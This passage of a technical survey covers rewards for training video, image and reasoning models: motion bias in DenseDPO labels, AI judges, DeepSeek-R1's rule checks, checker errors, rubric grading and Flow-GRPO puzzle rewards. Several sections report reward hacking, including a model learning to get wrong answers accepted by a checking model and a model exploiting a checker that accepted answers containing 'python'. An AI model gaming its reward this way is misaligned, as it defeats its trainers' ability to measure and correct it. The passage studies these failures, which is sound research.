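Reversing 20% of the labels did little harm, while reversing 40% removed most of the improvement over the original model. Halving the number of labels did less damage than reversing 40% of them, and Wu and colleagues suggest that label quality may matter more than quantity.

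Simple counting may be enough to explain this, though. If every wrong label cancels a right one, 100 labels with 20 reversed are equivalent to 80 − 20 = 60 correct ones, and 100 with 40 reversed are equivalent to 20. Half the labels, with none reversed, count as 50. The quality scores fall in the same order as these label counts, from 100 to 60, 50 and 20. Doubling the set still improved every measure, so the gains from adding labels had not run out at 10,000 pairs.

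Dynamic degree hardly changed in any of these runs. Even with 40% of the labels reversed, it stayed at 84.3, slightly above its value before training. This suggests that the matched pairs preserve motion regardless of label quality.

The test covers only random mistakes, which partly cancel because they fall in different directions. A shared preference for clean, slow clips biases every label in the same direction, so collecting more labels of the same kind would reinforce the bias.

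### AI judges in place of annotators

Short segments are also easier for AI judges. OpenAI's o3 model, which had no special training for this task, chose the better clip in each pair. On whole five-second clips, it agreed with the human label 53.5% of the time, excluding ties, barely better than guessing. On one-second segments, it agreed 70.0% of the time. Taking a majority vote of its segment verdicts raised its agreement with the human labels on whole clips to 70.6%. VisionReward, which was trained on human labels, agreed 72.5% of the time on segments but only 62.1% on whole clips.

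The team told o3 in the prompt that the clips had similar motion and asked it to look for faults such as extra fingers or objects that appear from nowhere. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the clips the second time, and recorded a tie if the answers disagreed. This check alone raised accuracy on segments by about ten points.

DenseDPO trained on o3's segment labels came close to the version trained on human labels. It scored 0.842 against 0.863 for text alignment, 0.368 against 0.376 for visual quality and 0.672 against 0.680 for VisionReward's measure of motion. The gap was wider for consistency over time, at 0.598 against 0.632. The o3 version used 55,000 labelled pairs, 5.5 times as many as the human annotators labelled, so these results don't show that an AI label is as useful as a human one. The o3 model also misjudged complex actions such as tennis strokes and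 cartwheels, partly because a one-second segment is too short to show them in full.

Matching the motion also means that an AI judge does not have to compare clips with different amounts of motion, a comparison that such judges often get wrong. Wu and colleagues made frozen copies of 10,000 generated clips by repeating a single frame from each. VisionReward preferred the frozen copy about 70% of the time, and VideoReward about 18% to 20% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute VisionReward's error to the overall human preferences from which it learned how to weight its questions. But the weights that Xu and colleagues publish are zero for object motion and slightly positive for camera motion. The preference for frozen clips must therefore come from other qualities that the model rewards, such as a steady picture.

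A newer test suggests that mild loss of motion is harder to detect than a complete freeze. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each edited video with less motion. One showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and the last was frozen. VideoReward's motion score ranked at least one of these above the original in 98% of cases, and its overall score did so in 76%, compared with 75% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 graded a separate set of edits from 1 to 7. It gave frozen clips an average of 3.7, originals 5.29 and clips with every second frame shown twice 5.38, so it did not mark down the milder loss on average.

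### Feedback that goes straight into training

An AI judge's verdict on a pair reduces its findings to one of three words. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) instead uses a VLM's full answers as a reward, without pairs. The method turns a video's caption into several yes-or-no questions about whether a generated clip matches the prompt, obeys physics and looks clean. For physics and visual quality, the VLM also sees a real video with the same caption as a reference. Each question has a stored target answer, which is "yes" followed by a short explanation that the VLM wrote beforehand.

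The generator then makes a clip, and the loss is the average of

−log p(next word of the target answer | clip, question, earlier words of the answer),

where p is the probability that the VLM assigns. The loss is low when the clip makes the target answer likely. The VLM's own weights stay fixed, and training backpropagates the loss through the VLM and the video decoder into the last four denoising steps. The VLM sees only ten evenly spaced frames from each 49-frame clip, so the gradient comes from those frames alone.

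The experiments used Wan2.1, an open generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and about 5,000 captioned videos. The overall score on VBench-2.0 rose from 52.99 to 55.38, while training on VideoReward's score raised it to 53.55. With yes-or-no answers alone it reached 53.30, and with explanations taken from other videos it fell to 52.47, so the content of the explanations mattered. Without the matching real videos it was 53.15, too close to the original 52.99 for the difference to mean much. The method avoids preference labels but still depends on suitable real footage, and its results collapse after about 3,000 training steps.

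Sixteen people compared the tuned generator with the original on 600 pairs of clips. They were told to judge only how faithfully each clip followed its prompt. They preferred the tuned version in 29% of comparisons and the original in 17%, and called the other 54% ties. The result is good evidence of a modest improvement in prompt-following, but it doesn't show whether people found the videos better overall or livelier. The study also didn't compare *Diffusion-DRF* with a generator trained on human labels.

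### How much of the bias lies in the pairs

Ordinary DPO and StructuralDPO used the same prompts, labelling procedure and loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the pairs were built. On MotionBench, ordinary DPO lost 11.1 points of dynamic degree and StructuralDPO lost 3.7, so matching the motion within each pair prevented about two thirds of the loss. On VideoJAM-bench, it prevented the whole loss. Much of the bias in these experiments therefore came from how the pairs were built, and better data collection can reduce it without replacing the annotators.

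People don't seem to prefer slow videos for their own sake. Li and colleagues showed 25 raters original edits beside versions with repeated frames. The raters chose the original in 96% of votes when every second frame was repeated and in 98% when every fourth was. Repeated frames make a clip stutter, unlike smooth slow motion, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the result fits the view that annotators choose slow clips because fast ones contain more faults. If so, the bias should shrink as generators get better at fast motion.

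DenseDPO needs a real video for every training prompt. Because the two clips in each pair move alike, the generator also can't learn from the labels to produce more motion. Wu and colleagues suggest starting both clips from the same still image instead, which would keep the scene similar but allow more variation.

Developers who already have ordinary pairs can try to correct for motion afterwards. Xu and colleagues keep a pair only if the winner is at least as good as the loser on every dimension, including motion. DPO cut their model's motion score from 0.053 to 0.034 when they chose pairs by overall score, but only to 0.042 with the stricter selection, which avoided a little under half of the loss.

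*McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the pairs and changes their weights. The winner's weight is 0.5 + σ(d), where d is the amount by which the winner's motion scores exceed the loser's, and the loser's weight is 2 minus that. Two clips with equal motion both get a weight of 1, while a winner that moves far less than the loser gets close to 0.5 and the loser gets nearly 1.5. On the generator VideoCrafter2, an earlier method called VideoDPO had lowered dynamic degree from 42.5 to 32.6, and the weighted version reached 43.3. The weighted run also used labels from a different reward model, so the weights may not account for all of the gain. It is also unclear why the weights work, since giving a livelier loser more weight should push the generator harder away from it.

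## DeepSeek-R1: checking mathematics and code by rule, and where rules stop working

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model learned to reason mainly from rule checks, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. DeepSeek added preference rewards at the end of training because rule checks cover only a small part of what people ask a model to do.

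### Where rule-checked training came from

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, using rewards from a neural reward model rather than rule checks. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), that model came from Math-Shepherd, a procedure that scores a reasoning step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. Training with GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

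*Tulu 3* (November 2024), which presented an open recipe for post-training, gave rule-checked training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its recipe applies this method last, after supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the earlier stages and applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from two rule-based rewards with equal weight.

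The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box. A program compares it with the reference answer and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the model's code has to pass a set of test cases. The model earns the format reward by writing its reasoning between two set markers, separate from the answer. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound, so a lucky guess gets the full accuracy reward and a good derivation with a slip in the last line gets none.

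Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

The model's average accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer. Words that signal doubt or checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent, although the rewards did not depend on them.

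### Preference rewards for everything else

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also a poor general assistant. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built from the same base model by more conventional post-training, and with DeepSeek-R1 before and after its last stage of training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
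|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | Contest programming | 1134 | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests, with an AI judge | 70.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | General requests, with an AI judge | 85.5 | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

To make R1, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand solutions in a readable, conversational style. They then ran a round of rule-checked training, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. They had the resulting model generate solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of which were unrelated to reasoning.

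The last stage combined rule checks for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, labelled by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the lengths of winning and losing answers similar overall, so that the reward model wouldn't favour long ones. They trained a separate safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer marked safe or unsafe.

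The preference rewards were active for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the reward could keep rising while the model got worse at programming. Over the whole stage, the AlpacaEval score rose by about 25 points and ArenaHard by 17, but AIME by less than two. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, probably because the stage included more rule-checked programming. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so those scores don't directly measure how much people liked the answers.

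### What a rule check needs

The training problems suited rule checks. The answer to each of the 26,000 mathematics questions is a number, an expression or an equation. Guo and colleagues left out proofs because they are hard to check for correctness.

A rule check needs an agreed definition of correctness and a reference answer or executable test that captures it. A program must also be able to read the output, and checking it must take far fewer resources than producing it, since training may repeat the check millions of times.

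The integral of sin x · cos x meets all these conditions. An answer is correct if its derivative is sin x · cos x, and a program can test that almost instantly. Comparing the answer with a stored one is less reliable. Both (sin² x)/2 and −(cos² x)/2 are correct, but they differ by the constant 1/2, so a checker that tests only for equality would reject one if the other were stored.

A sorting function is also easy to check. A program can confirm, for thousands of lists, that the output contains the same items as the input and is in ascending order. Both tests are needed because a function that always returns an empty list would pass a test of order alone. A function that passes both tests on all of these lists could still fail on a list that wasn't tested.

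An essay does not meet the first condition. A program can count its words or look for a required name, but readers have no agreed standard for what makes an essay good. A reference essay wouldn't help much either, because a very different essay could be just as good.

A video of a falling cup only partly meets the conditions for checking by rule. The laws of motion determine how the cup should accelerate, so that part of the clip has a right answer. But the output is pixels, and before a rule can apply, a detector has to locate the cup in each frame. The detector is usually a neural network, which can be wrong. Checking the acceleration also doesn't show whether the cup keeps its shape or breaks plausibly when it lands.

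A task can meet all the other conditions and still take too long to check. Tests of real software can be slow to run, so Guo and colleagues did little large-scale reward training on software engineering. R1 fixed 49.2% of the real bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a much smaller gain than in mathematics.

Even mathematics is only partly suitable for checking by rule. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites an analysis by Su and colleagues in which 60.3% of mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4% of complex questions from several subjects.

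Developers can make more questions checkable by offering multiple-choice answers, as in the 22,000 science questions used for R1, but this changes the task. When Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of Qwen3-235B, an open model, fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some of the drop occurred because open questions are harder, but the models had also used the options as clues. In training, a random guess among four options would earn the full reward a quarter of the time.

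Software such as Lean can now check proofs by rule if they are written in a formal language. Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. But Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that Lean can't verify whether the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Right answers that a program rejects

Rule checks make mistakes even on mathematics problems with short answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. They used GPT-4o's verdicts, which closely matched human ones, as the reference. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers,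 such as 0.5π and 90°, or 180 minutes and 3 hours.

A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that ran four configurations of common checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

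Huang and colleagues found that checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. One checker accepted 47% of correct answers to general science questions. The Skywork team compared several checkers before training and adopted Math-Verify, but their *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that even this checker can go wrong on unusual formatting or problems with more than one answer.

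### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set was sometimes too strict.

Writing better tests is hard. In one audit in the review, a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the correct solution. DeepSeek also had a language model write tests for some of R1's programming examples, but it checked them against real submissions, discarding tests that correct programs failed and keeping those that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

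The reference can be at fault as well. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, another programming benchmark, contain errors.

### Asking a model to check the answer

A language model can compare an answer with a reference more flexibly than fixed rules can. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed about answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. This shows how poorly the rules coped with such answers, but it doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy because the sample contains only disagreements. The team got its best training results with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, as the checker. Four models trained on the team's problems gained between 7 and 18 points on the accompanying benchmark.

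Language models used as checkers accept wrong answers more often than rule checkers do. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH problems in which a rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

Huang and colleagues combined rules with a checking model, which they consulted only when the rules rejected an answer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with this hybrid, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, but training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. They then fine-tuned the checking model, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the model being trained had learned to get wrong answers accepted. Another checker, which gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning,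 stayed reliable throughout training.

### How much error training can tolerate

Simple arithmetic suggests that training should survive many random errors. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and FN the share of correct answers that it rejects. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 − FN and a wrong answer earns FP. GRPO compares outputs with their group's mean, so what drives learning is the difference between the two:

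J = 1 − FP − FN.

For the two checkers in the MATH comparison, J is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. Correct answers earn more in both cases, so training should move in the right direction, though more slowly with the language model. If J is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same and the model learns nothing. If J is negative, the model learns to be wrong. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects the speed.)

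Experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review mostly fit this account. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a MATH test set, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The type of error also matters. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 with no errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were correct programs rejected and 14.6 when most were incorrect programs accepted.

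Much of the evidence that training tolerates inaccurate rewards comes from one family of models, Qwen, which was used in 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH test set when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. It may have seen the problems before, which could make a very poor reward look harmless. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

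Checker errors do much more harm to training when the model can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the model did not learn to use it. A checker's error rate before training is therefore only a rough guide to its error rate during training, since a rare error can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

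### Grading open-ended answers with a rubric

A letter or an essay has no reference answer, but developers can still specify some of what would make it good. They can use a rubric, which lists weighted criteria that a language model judges separately. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the criteria from the prompt alone, before training began, so every rollout for a prompt is judged by the same criteria.

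Suppose the prompt asks for a letter telling parents that a storm has moved a school's sports day from Friday to Monday. The letter must have at most 150 words and must not contain the word "unfortunately". A rubric and one possible set of verdicts might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States both the old and the new day | 4 | Yes (1) | 4 |
| Tells parents what children should bring | 3 | Partly (0.5) | 1.5 |
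| Gives the storm as the reason | 2 | Yes (1) | 2 |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | No (0) | 0 |

The letter earns 7.5 of 10 points, so its rubric score is 0.75. A program checks the two explicit limits. The letter is short enough but contains the forbidden word, which gives 0.5. The judging model also marks the letter as a whole, since separate criteria can miss how well the parts fit together, and gives it 8 out of 10. With equal weights, the reward is

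(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.68.

If the model removed the forbidden word and nothing else changed, the reward would rise to 0.85.

Weng and colleagues trained four models on 13,000 prompts with this kind of reward and gradually reduced the weight of the overall mark. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The largest single gain was for Qwen3-4B in creative writing, from 59.4 to 79.8. But AI judges also score the writing benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gain human readers would notice.

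Some rubrics subtract points for faults. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, including negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive weights. An answer that earns 7 of 10 possible points but contains a fault worth −4 scores 0.3.

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misreads the answer or because the rubric omits something important, and a better judge helps only with misreading. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training with rubrics based on reference answers, but 32.0 with rubrics written without them.

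### Whether a cheap grader is good enough

Grading every criterion with a frontier model would be expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared up to twelve grading models on medical, legal and financial tasks. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with each grader, and three frontier models scored the results.

Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, averaged within 0.01 of the best grader on a scale with a maximum of 1. It achieved 95% of the available improvement at about 1% of the estimated cost of grading with frontier models. The team chose Gemma after seeing the results, which makes it look somewhat better than if they had chosen it in advance. An even cheaper option was 0.027 behind on average but 0.062 behind on one medical test.

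Closer agreement with the frontier models didn't always make a grader better for training. On the medical tasks, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, yet the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 with Grok. One possible reason is that GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a grader that scores them all too low by the same amount can still rank them correctly.

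A poor grader did do harm. The smallest Qwen3 model scored well below its starting score after training on grades from LFM2 24B, which agreed much less with the frontier models. Qwen3 8B also got worse when it learned from its own grades, although it agreed with the frontier models about as much as Gemma 4 26B did on the harder medical tasks. Plesner and colleagues found it too expensive to use a frontier model as the grader in training, so the experiments can't show how well one would have done.

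### Does disagreement limit preference training?

Ball argues that training on preferences has an inherent limit, because annotators disagree on 30% to 50% of subtle comparisons, better guidelines don't reduce the disagreement, and more computing power only amplifies it. In Ball's view, checks of explicit requirements don't have this limit, because the models that do the checking keep improving.

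Ball had five annotators judge 500 outputs. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 when they judged whether an output was good medical advice, and 0.73 when they judged whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged known risks. It was 0.98 when they ran a program and reported its verdict, but that figure mainly reflects the program giving everyone the same verdict. The second question is also narrower than the first, since advice can recommend only approved drugs and still be bad.

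A training experiment by Ball gives better support for explicit checks. It used three tasks with clear rules: passing the correct result to a calculator, avoiding unsafe code and citing only the documents provided. Models trained with DPO on annotators' preferences broke the rules in 13.1% of cases, compared with 5.8% when the DPO pairs were built from pass-or-fail checks. The full CAPE method, which corrects failed outputs and trains on the corrected versions, reached 2.5%. Replacing the labels alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. But the experiment doesn't establish that disagreement caused the higher violation rate, because the annotators may have paid attention to qualities other than the rules.

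The amount of noise also seems to depend heavily on the dataset, so the range of 30% to 50% may not apply everywhere. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the labels in the public dataset HelpSteer are unreliable, compared with 47.8% in SHP, another public dataset. These figures come from an algorithm that flags suspect labels, not from direct measurements of disagreement.

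Random disagreement does not prevent learning either. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 65% of the time, two annotators disagree on about 46% of pairs (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), near the top of Ball's range. But a majority of five is right 76% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right more than 99% of the time. A reward model can average out errors in a similar way by learning from many related comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work concluding that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured. In the DenseDPO experiments, reversing a fifth of the labels did little harm.

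Averaging labels can't remove a shared bias, such as the one towards slow clips, or settle differences in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in labels from cases where several answers are valid because users want different things. If 60% of users want detailed answers and 40% want short ones, a model that answers everyone in the same style can suit at most 60% of them, however many labels it learns from. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each annotator's labels separate, so that a reward model can represent their different preferences.

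Better labelling can reduce part of the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Verified labels with clear guidelines substantially improved the models on every benchmark tested, although some preferences remained ill-defined.

Explicit checks don't automatically improve with scale, either. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed set of rules recognises fewer correct answers as the model it checks gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Ball's argument therefore depends on the checker improving fast enough to keep up with the model.

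Ball accepts that beauty, humour and novelty still require preference learning, but considers them a small part of what goes wrong in practice. That may be true of the business tasks *CAPE* mainly addresses, where a company can write down what it requires. It is less likely to be true of video, where viewers care a lot about how a clip looks and moves.

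## Flow-GRPO and VideoRLVR: images and videos that a program can check

A program can check whether an image meets some requests, such as showing four giraffes or spelling the word on a bakery's sign correctly. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used such checks to train an image generator with Flow-GRPO, their version of GRPO for flow models. In May 2026, VideoRLVR extended the method to videos of mazes and other puzzles.

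### Three rewards for one generator

The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model. The team trained it on three tasks in separate runs.

The first task used GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. A neural detector finds the objects in each image, and fixed rules score the result. If a prompt asks for N objects and the detector finds M, the reward for counting is

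1 − |M − N| / N.

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the image shows three, the image earns a reward of 0.75. For a prompt about colour or position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

In the second task, the generator had to draw a sign with a given text on it. Character-recognition software reads the sign, and the reward is

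max(1 − E / L, 0),

where L is the length of the requested text and E is the smallest number of single-character changes that would correct the sign. "BAKRY" in place of "BAKERY" needs one change and has a target length of six, so it earns 0.83.

For the third task, the reward came from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images generated from the same prompt. The experiments therefore used both rule checks and learned preferences as rewards for the same generator.

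The team built the training prompts for the first task from GenEval's own templates but removed any that matched a test prompt. Most of the prompts targeted what the generator did badly, with seven about position for every one about colour alone.

### Adding chance to the sampler

Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each denoising step, because GRPO needs every step to have a probability. Write z for the current noisy image, t for its noise level, v for the velocity the model predicts and s for the size of the step. The ordinary sampler computes

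next z = z − s·v.

Flow-GRPO computes

next z = z − s·v − s·(σ²/2t)·m + σ·√s·e.

Here e is a fresh random number for each pixel, with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the amount of new noise. m = z + (1 − t)·v is the model's estimate of the noise already in the image. The term with m removes a little extra old noise to offset the new noise. With small steps, the images at each noise level then have the same overall distribution as in the ordinary sampler, so the added randomness shouldn't make them worse.

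The pixel in the earlier flow matching example has brightness 0.8 and noise −0.4. Halfway through denoising, z is 0.2 and v is −1.2, so m is 0.2 + 0.5·(−1.2) = −0.4, which is exactly the noise. With a step of 0.1, the ordinary sampler always moves to 0.32. With σ = 0.7, Flow-GRPO instead draws the next value from a bell curve centred on 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.22. If it draws 0.50, training shifts the centre of the curve towards 0.50 when the finished image scores above its group's average, and away from 0.50 when the image scores below it.

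The experiments used a noise level of σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. With a = 0.1, the images in a group were too alike and the reward rose slowly. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 did not help further, and much more noise than that ruined the images, so they all received zero reward.

The team also used only 10 denoising steps for training rollouts, instead of the usual 40. These images had blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO depends only on which of the 24 images for a prompt are better than the others. The finished generator still used 40 steps and produced normal images.

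### Results with and without the KL penalty

All three rewards rose substantially. On GenEval, the share of correct images increased from 63% to 95%, with the largest gains in position (24% to 99%) and counting (50% to 95%). To check whether image quality had dropped, the team scored the generators on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the tasks. In the table, higher scores are better for both DeQA, a model that rates distortion and blur, and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences.

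| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object checks | Yes | 0.95 (from 0.63) | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Object checks | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Text check | Yes | 0.92 (from 0.59) | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text check | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 (from 21.72) | 4.22 | 1.28 |
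| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |

Without the penalty, the generators trained on rule checks earned about the same reward but produced much worse pictures, because the rules cover only objects and letters. With the penalty, DeQA scores stayed close to their starting values and ImageReward rose. A separate aesthetic score fell slightly after training on object checks, from 5.39 to 5.25.

Training on PickScore without the penalty caused a different problem. Image quality held up, but different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures in a single style. Liu and colleagues show this with sample images but don't measure it, so it is hard to say how much variety the penalty preserved. They also point out that PickScore overlaps with the models that rated quality, which makes those ratings weaker evidence for this task than for the other two.

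Training runs with the penalty eventually reached the same reward as runs without it and kept their image quality. This suggests that the penalty does more than slow training down, and that stopping early would not work as well. Even with the penalty, the team still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

The generator also improved on prompts unlike those it was trained on. After training on 60 kinds of object, its accuracy on 20 other kinds rose from 64% to 90%. Training on requests for two to four objects raised accuracy on requests for five or six from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, the score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for textures fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

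### Successors and the limits of the detector

Later methods have mostly made this training faster. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, whereas Flow-GRPO took 5,600 to reach 0.95. AWM matched Flow-GRPO on all three tasks 8 to 24 times faster. *OP-GRPO* (2026) saves computation by reusing rollouts from earlier versions of the generator, weighted to correct for the difference between those versions and the current one.

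*Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) applies the text reward to generators designed to produce an image in a few steps. Training raised the text accuracy of one of them, sCM, from 0.66 to 0.90 at 15 steps. Its DeQA score also rose, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.53 to 0.46, so even a recent method can lose some general appeal as text accuracy improves.

At such high scores, errors in the checker become important. In *GenEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, the checker agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. The detector is now out of date for the images it has to check. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of the method's images that GenEval had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) did meet the prompt.

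The re-examination covered only images the detector had rejected, so it gives no estimate of how often the detector accepts a wrong one. The images also came from a different generator from Flow-GRPO's. Still, if most remaining failures are detector errors, a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 may mean only that a generator has learned to draw objects in a way the detector recognises.

### Puzzles as videos

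*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* avoids most of the difficulty of reading pictures by using simple drawings on a grid. Its training method, VideoRLVR, starts from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video generator with five billion parameters. The generator receives a picture of an unsolved puzzle and a written instruction, and has to produce an 81-frame video of the solution. There are three kinds of puzzle:

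- In a maze, the video must draw a path from the start to the goal without crossing a wall.
- In FlowFree, the grid contains pairs of coloured dots. The video must join each pair with a path of its colour, and the paths must fill the grid without overlapping.
- In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a bad push may be impossible to undo.

A program creates each puzzle along with at least one solution. It makes a FlowFree puzzle by drawing one long path through every cell of the grid, cutting it into pieces and keeping only the two ends of each piece as dots. For Sokoban, it searches through sequences of moves and discards any level it can't solve within a set limit. The team made 10,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles of each kind, and varied the colours so that the model couldn't rely on them.

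Training began with five passes of supervised fine-tuning on videos of correct solutions. The team then applied Flow-GRPO's random sampling with 16 videos per puzzle. They added noise and updated the model only in the first 10 of 20 denoising steps, which determine the layout. The resulting model solved 72.2% of the mazes, compared with 72.3% when they used all 20 steps.

### Partial credit

Each kind of puzzle has its own reward. For mazes it is

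R = connection × walls,

where the first factor measures how far the path connects the start to the goal and the second falls when the path crosses walls. A path that reaches the goal by cutting through many walls might score 1 and 0.2. The product is 0.2, while an average would give it a generous 0.6. The team chose multiplication because it separates good attempts from bad ones more sharply within a group.

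For Sokoban, the reward is

R = 0.5 × boxes on targets + 0.5 × legal moves,

so a video can't earn full marks by making a box jump to its target. For FlowFree, it is

R = 0.15 × valid paths + 0.35 × dots preserved + 0.30 × connected colours + 0.20 × cells filled.

The third part checks whether all the cells of one colour touch. Preserving the dots has the largest weight, presumably because a video generator can easily repaint the puzzle into one that is easier to solve.

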